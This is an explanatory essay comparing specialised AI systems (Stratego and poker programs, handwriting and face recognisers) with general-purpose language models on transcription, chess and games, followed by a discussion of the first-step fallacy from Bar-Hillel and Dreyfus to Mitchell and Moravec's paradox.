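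DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon and ranked third there. This suggested it was close to the best human players, but *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that most strong players had already left the site. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses typical of one. The paper presents a rival system, but DeepNash's later results support the criticism. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

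The rival system, Ataraxos, returned to search. It has a "belief network" that estimates the opponent's hidden pieces from the game so far. Before each move, the program samples possible arrangements from this network and plays out its candidate moves from each one. It then shifts its usual move probabilities towards the moves that did well, and picks a move at random according to the new probabilities.

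Search with a penalty for departing from the usual probabilities raised the program's Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218. Without the penalty, search lowered the rating to 1,733. The unrestricted search had exploited quirks of the program's own play that other opponents didn't share.

Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer had three weeks, knew that the program would not adapt, and received extra money for wins and draws. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship. These results are good evidence of superhuman play against people, although an opponent trained specifically to beat Ataraxos, like the one that beat KataGo, might find a weakness.

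Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate, partly from a DeepNash researcher's recollection, that training DeepNash would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million at 2025 prices. Ataraxos also learned from far fewer games, about 160 million compared with DeepNash's 5.5 billion, so cheaper chips explain only part of the difference.

### What the systems shared and what each team rebuilt

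All these programs learned by playing simulated games at high speed, and each game ended with an exact score. They differed in how much they used human games, whether they looked ahead during play, and what their designers had to add to self-play.

| System | Learned from human games? | Looked ahead during play? | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus and Pluribus | No | Yes | Regret minimisation |
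| AlphaStar | Yes | No | League of opponents |
| OpenAI Five | No | No | Intermediate rewards and very large scale |
| Cicero | Yes | Yes | Language model guided by a planner |
| DeepNash | No | No | Penalty for leaving a reference strategy |
| Ataraxos | No | Yes | Network that guesses hidden pieces |

Each team also had to represent its game's situations and actions in a form the program could use, and none of the trained systems could play another system's game. Ataraxos comes closest to a general method. Sokota and colleagues used the same design, with separate training, for a shorter form of Stratego, the Chinese card game dou dizhu and the cooperative card game Hanabi. The resulting systems beat top players at the short form of Stratego and outperformed the best existing programs at the two card games. In Hanabi, however, Ataraxos played with copies of itself, so its scores don't show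 whether it could cooperate well with people, which self-play had failed to achieve in Diplomacy.

Cicero reused knowledge as well as a method. Its language model kept what it had learned from internet text, so Cicero did not have to learn English from a board game, but the planner still had to supply the strategy.

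## How general-purpose models do on the same tasks

The postal readers, face recognisers and game programs each did one kind of job. A general-purpose model will attempt all of them, and can transcribe a photographed letter, choose a chess move and bluff at poker without retraining. By 2026 the best of these models were about as accurate as dedicated software on neat modern handwriting, but their accuracy on handwriting overall varied enormously from one collection of documents to another. Several played chess better than an average amateur, though all were still far weaker than chess engines.

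### Handwriting

Transcription tests usually report a character error rate. This is the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the output, divided by the number of characters in the true text. Reading "cheque" as "chegue" is one error in six characters, or 17%. The rate can exceed 100% if the software adds a lot of text that is not on the page. The word error rate counts whole words in the same way.

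In *METATR* (2026), Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant tested both kinds of system in early 2026 on 453 images from 17 collections, covering 29 languages. They told the general-purpose models to extract the text from each image and add nothing. The table gives character error rates for three of those models and for Azure Layout, Microsoft's commercial document reader.

| Handwritten documents | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Azure Layout |
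|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Modern English paragraphs | 4.0% | 4.4% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| Modern French letters | 3.9% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| French personal writings, 1914–1918 | 5.4% | 12.3% | 25.8% | 29.3% |
| Dutch ships' journals, 16th–18th centuries | 49.7% | 27.8% | 77.4% | 53.4% |
| German official records, 1470–1805 | 56.3% | 48.8% | 72.8% | 72.9% |
| All handwritten documents in the test | 28.5% | 31.2% | 59.5% | 49.1% |

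The differences on the modern pages are too small to matter, since each of the two collections contributed only ten images. Both have also been standard tests for more than two decades, so the models may have been trained on some of the pages. The differences between systems were much clearer on the older documents. Gemini and Claude did much better than Azure Layout on the wartime French writings, but no system read the German records well enough to use without heavy correction.

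Dedicated systems were narrow even within handwriting. PeroOCR, an academic program for historical documents, had the lowest error rate on Czech pages, at 0.9%, but its error rate on the modern English paragraphs was 67.6%. Churro, a small model trained specifically on historical documents, had an error rate of 29.7% on Turkish pages from the collection its training data came from, compared with 63.6% for Gemini 3 Pro.

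Churro lost that advantage on unfamiliar collections. *ATHAAR* (November 2026) tested it on medieval Arabic scientific manuscripts. Even with three examples to follow, its character error rate was between 59% and 87%, because it often kept writing when it should have stopped. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model from late 2025, had character error rates between 16% and 22%. That is still a lot of mistakes in Arabic, where one misread dot can change a word, and Gemini's word error rate was three to four times its character error rate.

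The two kinds of system can also work together. *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) describes a dedicated network, trained on medieval legal handwriting, that got 21% of words wrong. Adding simple statistics about which words tend to follow each other reduced the error rate to 18%, and having Gemini 3 Pro correct the result reduced it to 12%. In one of the court cases, though, Gemini's corrections made the transcription worse.

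General-purpose models still make some mistakes that a digit reader could not. They can hallucinate, writing a fluent phrase that is not on the page, or read the columns of a page in the wrong order. *Quid est VERITAS?* (2026) mentions "over-historicisation" in tests on eighteenth-century Russian texts, where models added old-fashioned features that the writer had not used. Boillet and colleagues looked for hallucinations in five documents of varying difficulty and found them in GPT-5.1's output for one document and in none of Gemini's or Claude's.

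The older systems were economical because they passed only doubtful readings to a person. Invented text undermines that arrangement, because a plausible but invented word won't be flagged for review unless the developer adds a separate measure of confidence. Without one, somebody has to check the whole transcription against the page.

Gemini 3 Pro was also slower, taking at least 43 seconds on each of the five documents, one of which had only 68 words. Azure Layout took between 5 and 18 seconds, and PeroOCR never took more than about 10. Response times for online models depend partly on how busy the provider's computers are, but a machine that sorts several letters a second would need a very large number of Gemini requests running at once to keep up.

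None of these tests included reading postcodes or cheque amounts, the tasks that narrow systems had mastered. A 4% error rate on English sentences is a poor guide to how well a model would do on those tasks, because the surrounding words help it guess an unclear letter but seldom an unclear digit.

### Faces

Scores for naming people in photographs are hard to interpret because they depend both on whether a model can recognise a face and on whether its developer allows it to say so. Some developers have trained or instructed their models not to identify real people from their faces, largely for privacy reasons. A refusal therefore does not show whether the model could have named the person, since these models are meant to refuse whether or not they recognise the face.

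Verification, which means deciding whether two pictures show the same person, is a better test of ability because the model never has to name anyone. The pictures should be new and show people who are not famous. With a well-known collection such as Labeled Faces in the Wild, a model might recognise the celebrities from captioned pictures on the web and never compare the two faces.

A general-purpose model that did well at verification would still not be a substitute for the systems that NIST tests. Those systems can search a gallery quickly by comparing stored embeddings. A model that could only answer questions about pairs of pictures would have to answer 12 million of them to search a gallery of 12 million people. If it answered only yes or no, the operator would also have no threshold to adjust.

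### Chess ratings in 2025

Chess is easier to test because nobody objects to a model answering and an engine can judge every move. Models played surprisingly badly in the first large tests. In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) first matched models against an opponent that chose its moves at random. On each turn, a model could request a diagram of the board, request a list of the legal moves, or make a move. It lost if it repeatedly failed to give a valid answer.

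Of the 44 models in the main comparison, 29 had no special training in reasoning. On average, these models won 0.7% of their games by checkmate and lost 72% because they failed to follow the instructions. The other 15 were reasoning models, which developers train to write out long workings before they answer. They won an average of 45% of their games, and OpenAI's o3 at its medium setting won all 30 of its games.

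The team then had the strongest models play a chess engine set to various skill levels, and calculated Elo ratings from the results. The highest rating was 758, for o3 at its low setting, on a scale based on the website Chess.com. Kolasani and colleagues describe this as only slightly above the site's average.

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion after testing 13 models in more than 800 games. No model beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateur players and is rated about 1600 on the website Lichess. A few finished below a player that moved at random, mostly because they forfeited games by failing to give a legal move in the right format.

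### Chess ratings in 2026

Those results are now out of date. A hobbyist leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, includes models released up to November 2026, several of which rate well above Maia-1100. Each model receives the current position, a diagram and the moves so far. A model that gives an illegal move may try once more, but a second illegal move loses the game. The figures in brackets after the ratings are 95% confidence intervals.

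| Player | Released | Rating | Games | Moves legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium setting | November 2026 | 2243 (2038–2449) | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high setting | February 2026 | 2178 (1973–2384) | 18 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high setting | September 2026 | 1996 (1895–2096) | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high setting | November 2026 | 1867 (1637–2098) | 11 | 98.2% |
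| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1643 (1545–1741) | 118 | 99.6% |
| Maia-1100 | – | 1628 (fixed) | 537 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high setting | July 2026 | 1587 (1416–1758) | 23 | 98.7% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1334 (1079–1589) | 27 | 99.2% |
| Random mover | – | 400 (fixed) | 2,003 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5, high setting | April 2026 | 378 (258–498) | 38 | 97.2% |

The intervals are wide because games are expensive to run and most models have played few of them. The order of the top four is therefore uncertain, but the best models of late 2026 are clearly stronger than o3.

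Chess strength has not risen steadily with general ability, however. GPT-5.5 came out a year after o3 but is rated about the same as a player that moves at random. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model with no reasoning training, is rated higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, possibly because the older model learned an unusual amount from written records of chess games. Nobody could have predicted these ratings from the models' results on other tasks.

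Different tests also give the same model very different ratings. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) rates GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071, nearly 500 points above its leaderboard rating, and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201, close to its leaderboard rating. *ChessBench* (2026), an analysis the chatbot Claude wrote from another site's results, rates Gemini 3.1 Pro at only 1149. The tests use different opponents, instructions and rating scales, so a single chess rating for a language model means little without those details.

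Dedicated programs are stronger and much cheaper. Bhaskar and colleagues often paid more than $15 for GPT-5.6 Sol to play a single game at its high setting, and a free engine on a phone would easily beat the model.

### Illegal moves and the lost board

A chess engine keeps a record of where every piece stands and updates it after each move. It generates the legal moves from that record and picks one, so it can't choose an illegal one. A language model receives the position as text and writes its move as text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the move is legal.

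Suppose White's bishop is on its starting square, f1. Once the king's pawn has moved, White often plays the bishop to c4, so that move will appear in many of the written games a model was trained on. But if White also has a pawn on d3, it blocks the bishop's path. A model that relies on how often the move follows similar openings may still play the bishop to c4. To avoid this mistake, it has to work out which squares the bishop would cross and whether any are occupied.

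Li and Jiang (2026), in *Tracking vs. Deciding*, distinguish between two abilities a chess player needs: keeping track of the pieces and choosing a good move. *ChessArena* tested the first in "blindfold" games, where models saw only the list of moves so far and had to work out the position. The strongest models, including o3, still played competently. In a separate test, o3 could also name the piece on a given square and list its legal moves almost perfectly. Some weaker models made illegal moves more than 5% of the time even when they had the full list of legal ones, so not every illegal move comes from losing track of the board.

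Small error rates add up over a game. If 99.5% of a model's moves are legal, the chance of at least one illegal attempt in 40 moves is about 18%, assuming the errors are independent. At 98.2%, it is about 52%. Few competent players would make an illegal move in half their games. However, the leaderboard gives models a second chance after an illegal move, so most of these errors don't decide the result.

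How well language models play chess depends a lot on how familiar the position is. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested models on three sets of 500 positions. The first set contained positions that had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of strong players' games. The second contained positions reached by ten random moves from each side, excluding any in the database. The third had the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, in arrangements that would almost never arise in a real game. The table shows how often two models gave illegal moves, each at its lowest reasoning setting.

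| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Familiar from strong players' games | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| After ten random moves by each side | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Pieces on random squares | 51.6% | 72.0% |

The rules are the same in all three sets, so a player who had fully learned them should not break them far more often in unfamiliar positions. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned by self-play, made no illegal moves in any set. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that the models depend heavily on patterns from familiar positions.

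Across the three sets, 14.4% of Claude's answers were not valid chess notation. The researchers counted these as illegal moves, and they make up almost half of Claude's illegal moves. Invalid notation doesn't explain Gemini's results, since fewer than 0.5% of its answers had this problem. The researchers also found the same overall pattern when they used a second notation.

More reasoning helped a lot. The researchers scored each move by how much it worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, and gave illegal moves the maximum penalty of 1,000. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's average loss fell by 65% on the random boards, to 299, and by 77% on familiar positions, to 12. Pleiss and colleagues stress that the relative gap between the two widened, and suggest that reasoning mainly helps models use what they have memorised. But performance on the random boards improved far more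 in absolute terms, which is hard to explain by better recall alone.

The study did not compare the models with human players, and random boards may be harder to play. It also tested no model newer than February 2026, and GPT-5 was the only model it tested above the lowest reasoning setting. The study is good evidence that models answering quickly had not fully learned the rules of chess, but much weaker evidence about the reasoning models that now make legal moves more than 99% of the time in ordinary games.

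Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) also tests play in new positions, using 100 computer-generated puzzles that each have one best move. When the research group published the test in December 2025, every leading model solved fewer than 40% of them. Five people, most of them strong club players or better, each tried a sample of 20 and solved between 40% and 75%. The sample was slightly harder than the full set, so the people's advantage was probably a little larger than the difference in scores.

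### Poker, Werewolf and an unfamiliar card game

In 2025 Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data science competitions, and Google DeepMind launched Game Arena, where general-purpose models play each other. The first game was chess. According to Chessdom, the models played from text alone, with no tools and no program to check their moves, and o3 won the opening exhibition. The exhibition was a knockout, which is too short to rank players reliably, so a separate league decided the standings. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* promised over a hundred games between every pair of models, but the organisers later said more than 40.

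In February 2026, Game Arena added two games with hidden information. One was two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the form of poker that Libratus had mastered nine years earlier. The other was Werewolf, in which villagers use discussion and votes to identify the few players who are secretly werewolves. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led both the chess and Werewolf rankings. In Werewolf, they could notice when a player's public claims did not match that player's votes.

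Werewolf, like Diplomacy, requires players to persuade and deceive one another. Meta's Cicero needed a purpose-built planner and 40,000 human games to play Diplomacy, while the models in Game Arena needed only instructions to play Werewolf. This is a gain in breadth, but Game Arena ranks models only against other models. The top-ranked poker model could still lose heavily to Libratus or a professional, and experienced people might easily see through the best Werewolf model.

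Kelly also writes that language models play chess by pattern recognition and "intuition", as people do, and that their written reasoning mentions ideas such as king safety. Such reasoning shows that the models can discuss a position the way players do, but it is weaker evidence of how they choose moves, since the reasons a model gives may have had little to do with its choice.

General-purpose models still largely lack the self-taught game programs' ability to improve through repeated play. Epoch AI had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 play part of a card game called Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times each. The researchers gave the models the rulebook, a database of the cards and a map, and encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes. Their scores did not improve, and stayed far below an expert's 20 points out of 21. AlphaZero's weights changed after every batch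 of games, but a general-purpose model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so it can carry lessons from one game to the next only in its notes.

### Queen: a language model joined to a chess network

In October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues introduced Queen, an attempt to combine a chess engine's strength with a language model's ability to explain. They connected the network from Leela Chess Zero, which plays at close to superhuman strength even without search, to SmolLM3, a small language model with almost no training in chess. The layers they added let the language model use the chess network's internal numbers for each of the 64 squares as it writes.

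Training had three phases:

1. A program generated questions about positions, such as which piece stands on a square, which captures are possible, or where the pieces will be after a given series of moves. The two original networks stayed fixed while the connecting layers learned to find the answers in the chess network's numbers. By the end, the system answered at least 96% of each kind of question correctly.
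2. The researchers fine-tuned the system on about 8,400 explanations of chess positions written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Its rating at this point was 1782.
3. The system then suggested three moves in a position and analysed the position after each one. Another language model merged the three analyses into a single explanation of the original position. If this led to better moves, according to the engine Stockfish, it became a new training example. The researchers repeated the process seven times.

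The last phase of training works much like AlphaGo Zero's, but uses written explanations instead of move probabilities. Queen's final rating was 2697, close to the 2730 of a typical grandmaster in fast games on Lichess. The estimate is based on only 32 games, and one of the seven rounds lowered it by about 100 points, so small rating differences are unreliable. But Queen's lead of almost 500 points over Gemini 3.1 Pro is much too large to dismiss for that reason.

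To find out where the skill came from, the researchers removed the chess network from the early version rated 1782 and gave the language model a written list of the pieces instead. The rating dropped to 514, which seems to be the lowest possible, since another model that lost all 32 of its games also received it. The system's first move avoided a serious mistake in 73.9% of tactical puzzles with the chess network, but only 9.7% without it.

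The language model needed the chess network's knowledge, but it also had to learn how to read it. When the researchers kept the network but skipped the questions in phase one, the rating was again 514, and the puzzle figure was only 1.3%. The finished Queen did not merely copy the network, since it chose a different move 54% of the time in positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value.

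Queen's explanations are less impressive than its moves. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol grade how accurately each system used chess ideas, on a scale from 1 to 5. Queen scored 2.76, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro with 3.30 and GPT-5.6 Sol itself with 3.61. GPT-5.6 Sol may have favored its own explanations, but it also rated Gemini above Queen. Queen can therefore find a strong move but explain incorrectly why it is strong.

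### Does a model that uses an engine have the skill?

A general-purpose model with access to a computer can more easily play chess well by running Stockfish and repeating its moves, or by writing its own chess engine. Tests such as Game Arena forbid this because the engine would choose all the moves, but nothing prevents it outside a test.

There is a good case for crediting a general-purpose model with the moves of a chess engine it uses, because the boundary of a system is often arbitrary. AlphaGo combined its networks with ordinary search code, and the Buffalo address reader looked up street names in a database, yet both are still credited with their skills. A person who wants the best move also has no reason to care which part of the system found it. A model that can recognise when a problem needs a chess engine, a face recogniser or a handwriting reader, and can operate each of them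 correctly, can do all those jobs in practice.

There is also a case against crediting a model with the abilities of the tools it uses. Someone who secretly plays the moves of the chess engine Stockfish in a tournament is cheating, and nobody would call that person a superhuman chess player. The chess knowledge is in the engine, and without it the model plays at its own level. The model may also be unable to tell when the tool has gone wrong. And it can only use skills that somebody has already built into a tool, which is little help with an obscure medieval script or a newly invented game.

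Whether to test a model with or without tools depends on the purpose of the test. People deciding whether to use a system need to know what it can do with its tools, but finding out what the model has learned, or how well it will perform where no tool exists, requires testing it without them.

A model that writes a chess engine deserves more credit than one that only runs an engine, but the skill it shows is programming. Similarly, the people who built Deep Blue could not have beaten Kasparov themselves, and their success showed that they were excellent engineers. Writing a chess engine doesn't show much programming ability in a model, though, because the code of many engines is public. A much better test would be to give a model the rules of an unfamiliar game and see whether it could write a program that plays it well. A model that could do this for one new game after another would have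 a much broader ability than any of the programs it wrote, even if it played all the games badly itself.

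## The argument that narrow wins are not first steps

When a machine does something impressive, people often call it a first step toward general intelligence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives examples in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Deep Blue was called the first step of an AI revolution, IBM used the phrase for its quiz-playing system Watson, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 earned similar praise. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy. His argument shows that a narrow win doesn't guarantee progress toward general intelligence, but the win may still be evidence of progress. The general-purpose models of 2026 have also disproved several claims that Dreyfus and Mitchell made alongside this argument.

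### Bar-Hillel on translation and chess

Dreyfus took the term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and linguist who worked on machine translation in the early 1950s. Researchers solved many problems in the first year and came to believe a working translator was close. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) quotes Bar-Hillel's later explanation that they were mistaken because the problems they had solved were the easiest, and the few that remained were very hard.

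Bar-Hillel made a similar objection to John McCarthy, who in 1958 proposed a program that would reason from everyday facts. In McCarthy's example, the program works out that a person at a desk who needs to get to the airport should walk to the car. Bar-Hillel replied in *Discussion of the Paper* that a taxi might be cheaper, and that a machine with millions of facts in memory would need a way to pick out the relevant ones. He was not convinced that anyone had taken even the first step. McCarthy answered that the difficult ideas already arose in the simple example, so solving them there would make more complicated cases easy.

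In 1967 Bar-Hillel used chess to explain the fallacy. He said that a program that plays the first six or seven moves well may still be unable to play the rest of the game. According to Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023), he had just heard that a program at MIT played like a talented person with two years' experience, so he admitted that he might be wrong. When he later played the program at MIT, it followed standard openings until he deliberately made an inferior tenth move. It then calculated for a minute and a half and blundered.

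Bar-Hillel's general point was that going from nothing to a poor performance is a much smaller step than going from poor to good. This was true of both chess and translation. Chess programs reached the top about thirty years later, mainly by searching much further with the same basic method, but good machine translation needed a different method, in which neural networks learn from huge collections of text. Nobody could have told from the early results alone that the chess programs were first steps toward Deep Blue and that the translation programs led mostly to a dead end.

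### A man, a monkey and the moon

Dreyfus thought Bar-Hillel had been too generous. In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, he argued that people had underestimated the remaining work, but also that before calling something a first step, they needed a reason to believe that more steps of the same kind would eventually reach the goal.

Dreyfus had illustrated this in 1965 with a man climbing a tree. Two AI researchers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". By that definition, Dreyfus wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flying to the moon. He contrasted the climber with a spacecraft approaching the speed of light, which needs more and more energy for each gain in speed but can keep accelerating. The man in the tree can't reach the moon by climbing harder and needs a completely different method.

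The better-known version has a monkey instead of a man, and writers disagree about whom to credit. Hubert Dreyfus attributed the monkey to his brother Stuart, an engineer, in a 2012 paper on the history of the fallacy, and Mitchell follows that attribution. But Hubert had already used the comparison between a tree and the moon in his own writing in 1965 and 1972. Stuart may have suggested that comparison too, since Hubert thanked him, among others, for suggestions in the 1965 paper.

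In the 2012 paper, Dreyfus applied the argument to AI as a whole. He claimed that researchers had assumed since their earliest programs that they were moving along a continuum with AI at the end, so any improvement counted as progress. In *Introduction*, which opens the same journal issue, Müller (2012) summarises the paper's warning that it is risky to ignore the basic problems of AI just because the systems keep getting better. The basic problem Dreyfus had in mind was common sense.

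### The common-sense problem

Common sense is the ordinary knowledge that people use without noticing. *Why Symbolic AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 1998) uses a children's story from early research on language to explain the difficulty it poses for AI. Penny and Janet are buying presents for Jack's birthday. Janet decides to get a kite, but Penny tells her not to, because Jack already has a kite and "will make you take it back".

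A four-year-old knows that "it" means the new kite. A rule based on grammar would wrongly pick the kite Jack already owns, because that is the nearest one in the text. A programmer could add the rule that people don't want two of the same thing, but that rule fails for marbles, cookies and dollar bills. These exceptions have exceptions too, because somebody may already have too many marbles.

Adding facts also makes Bar-Hillel's question harder, because the program has to search through more of them to find the relevant ones. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, once thought that 100,000 facts might be enough. A generation later, according to Dreyfus, Minsky considered AI one of the hardest problems science had ever attempted.

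Dreyfus believed the whole approach was wrong because common sense is mostly a set of skills. A child learns about water by splashing, pouring and spilling it, and could not write down a theory of water. On this view, programs for diagnosing blood diseases or analysing chemicals worked only because their subjects were narrow enough not to need common sense. The same is largely true of a cheque reader. It needs information about which amounts are well formed, but not about why someone might pay a plumber.

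### The argument in steps

Dreyfus's argument can be set out as follows:

1. Programs have succeeded at restricted tasks, such as playing draughts or proving simple theorems.
2. They succeeded because these tasks don't require common sense.
3. General intelligence does require common sense.
4. A success is a first step only if more successes of the same kind would eventually reach the goal.
5. Nobody has shown that more successes of this kind would produce common sense.
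6. So nobody is entitled to call these successes first steps toward general intelligence.

The conclusion follows, and it was a fair criticism of the programs Dreyfus studied. However, it is easy to mistake "nobody has shown that this is a first step" for "this is not a first step", and a method can be a first step long before anyone has shown that it is.

In 1958 The New York Times reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, a simple neural network, to be the beginning of a computer that could walk, talk and be conscious. The prediction was far too optimistic, and by 1969 researchers had shown that perceptrons could solve only a limited range of problems. Yet Mitchell describes the perceptron as a rudimentary precursor of today's deep networks. By contrast, the General Problem Solver, a program of the same period that reasoned step by step toward a goal, looked promising until its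 creators abandoned it in 1967.

The MIT mathematician Seymour Papert attacked Dreyfus on similar grounds in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). Papert accused him of concluding that no program could do something because he could not imagine how one would do it. McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Dreyfus's*, was milder. He accepted most of the Dreyfus brothers' history but said that he had always expected AI to be a difficult scientific problem, so slow progress did not surprise him or suggest to him that he had chosen the wrong goal.

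### How much evidence is a narrow win?

An early success can be evidence that a method will lead to general intelligence, but it doesn't guarantee it. Suppose researchers think a new method has a 10% chance of eventually leading to general intelligence, and they test it on a difficult game. They think it has a 90% chance of winning if it will lead to general intelligence, and a 60% chance if it won't, because it may still happen to suit the game.

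In a hypothetical group of 1,000 methods like this one, 100 extend to general intelligence, and 90 of those win the game. Of the 900 that don't extend, 540 also win. So 90 of the 630 winners extend, or about 14%. A win therefore raises the probability that a method extends from 10% to 14%, which makes it only weak evidence.

A loss would have been more informative. Ten of the methods that extend would lose, along with 360 of the others, so the probability that the method extends would fall from 10% to about 3%. This is one reason narrow wins can be misleading. A method that can't win at chess probably won't lead to general intelligence, but neither will many of the methods that can.

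The strength of the evidence depends on how surprising the win would be if the method were a dead end. Deep Blue's victory would not be very surprising even then, because its designers had built it only for chess. It would be much more surprising for a dead-end method to produce a trained system that could do new tasks without retraining. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a method extends, and that the chance of it producing such a system is 50% if it does and 5% if it doesn't. Seeing such a system would then raise the chance that the method extends to 53%.

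All these numbers are invented, and people who start with different estimates will end with different ones. Someone who is certain that a method can't produce common sense gives that outcome a starting probability of zero, and no number of wins will raise it. Dreyfus came close to this position, so his low opinion of narrow wins depended mostly on his theory of common sense and was only as reliable as that theory.

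### Mitchell's version and the replies to it

Mitchell's 2021 paper revived the argument and applied it to deep learning. She traced AI researchers' frequent overconfidence to four mistaken assumptions. The first is that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. She devoted only a few paragraphs to it and agreed with Dreyfus that the unexpected obstacle had always been common sense. The other three assumptions are that what is easy for people is easy for machines, that using human words for machine abilities is harmless, and that intelligence is all in the brain and needs no body.

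Mitchell's point about words adds to Dreyfus's argument by helping to explain why the fallacy is so tempting. Drew McDermott, who later defended Deep Blue's intelligence, complained in 1976 about programmers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether they could still persuade anyone that it understood. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, describes a talk in which Mitchell applied the warning to programs that extract information from text. If people say such a program is "reading", they may assume it reads much as a person does.

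The names of tests can mislead in the same way. By 2021, programs had outscored people on tests of "reading comprehension" and "language understanding". Mitchell pointed out that these tests measured only very limited versions of the abilities they were named after, and that programs could often do well by using shortcuts. A shortcut is a pattern in the training examples that gives the right answer for the wrong reason, so it stops working when the examples change.

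One published reply accepted much of this but objected to her treatment of GPT-3. GPT-3, released in 2020, could often learn a task from a few examples in its instructions, which is called few-shot learning. Given three English words with their French translations and a fourth English word, it could translate the fourth without retraining. The reply argued that this was a real step toward general intelligence, and that the important gap was between tasks with almost unlimited practice, such as StarCraft, and tasks with very little data.

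The reply was right that few-shot learning differed from a win at chess. Mitchell herself had argued that a machine that had learned something in the human sense should be able to use it in different contexts. GPT-3 did this to a limited extent, which would have been surprising if it could only repeat its training. Developers later built today's general-purpose models by extending the same basic approach, so GPT-3 was clearly a step toward them. Whether it was also a step toward general intelligence depends on how that is defined and how much further the approach can go.

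### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer play draughts or pass an intelligence test like an adult, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. This is now called Moravec's paradox. Dreyfus notes the same irony in *The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior*, where he writes that computers had done best at abstract reasoning, which people considered uniquely human, and worst at abilities people share with animals, such as recognising patterns.

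Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so human brains have highly developed machinery for both. Deliberate reasoning is much newer. People notice reasoning because they find it hard, but they perceive and move so easily that these abilities don't seem to require skill.

In 1997, Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. That same year, by one account, the Postal Service's main system could read only about a quarter of handwritten addresses. Almost any literate adult could have read most of the rest. Deep Blue also needed a person to move its pieces, and in 2016 someone had to place AlphaGo's stones.

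Applied to particular abilities, the paradox has had mixed success:

- **Vision.** The paradox correctly suggested that seeing would be harder to automate than draughts. But the difficulty was mainly in writing the rules by hand. Networks that learned from millions of examples overcame much of it, as DeepFace did for faces, though old handwriting is still a problem even for general-purpose models.
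- **Conversation.** Minsky's version of the paradox was that "easy things are hard", and Mitchell included conversation among the easy things. Machines could not do it well in 2021, but general-purpose models can now talk fluently about almost any subject.
- **Movement.** The paradox has held up best here. Models became useful to programmers, lawyers and mathematicians before anyone had built a household robot that could do an ordinary person's range of chores in an unfamiliar home.
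- **Reasoning.** Closed games were fairly easy for machines, but open-ended reasoning was not. In 1960 one researcher reported that experts expected machines to prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years. It took about six decades.

The reader who defended GPT-3 in reply to Mitchell also reversed the paradox, arguing that if chess and Go had proved easier for machines than people expected, mathematics and physics might too. Another reader objected that chess and Go are finite games on a small board, while mathematics has no such limits. The objection was reasonable, but the prediction has held up for mathematics, where AI systems now produce new research results.

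The supply of examples or practice may be a better guide to what machines will find difficult. The web contains a huge record of what people write and what things look like, and a game program can play itself millions of times a day. There is no comparable record of how a hand adjusts its grip on a wet plate, and practising with real plates is slow. This would explain why machines could hold a conversation before they could do housework, which evolution alone does not explain. It also suggests that robots' physical skills could catch up quickly if they had a faster way to practise.

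### Which claims have survived

General-purpose models can answer questions about Jack's kite, and about newly written stories that depend on the same kind of unstated knowledge, without a programmer's list of facts about presents, marbles and cookies. The table shows how this and other developments affect the critics' main claims.

| Claim | Source | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A limited success doesn't guarantee the final goal | Bar-Hillel, Dreyfus, Mitchell | Survives |
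| Hand-written facts and rules won't produce common sense | Dreyfus | Survives, but concerns only older systems |
| Recognition based on a limited set of features has nearly reached its limit | Dreyfus, 1972 | Refuted |
| Major advances in AI need an entirely different sort of computer | Dreyfus, 1965 | Refuted |
| Nobody knows how to give machines humanlike common sense | Mitchell, 2021 | Refuted for much everyday knowledge |
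| Trained systems rely on shortcuts and can fail in unfamiliar situations | Mitchell, 2021 | Survives, though failures are less common |
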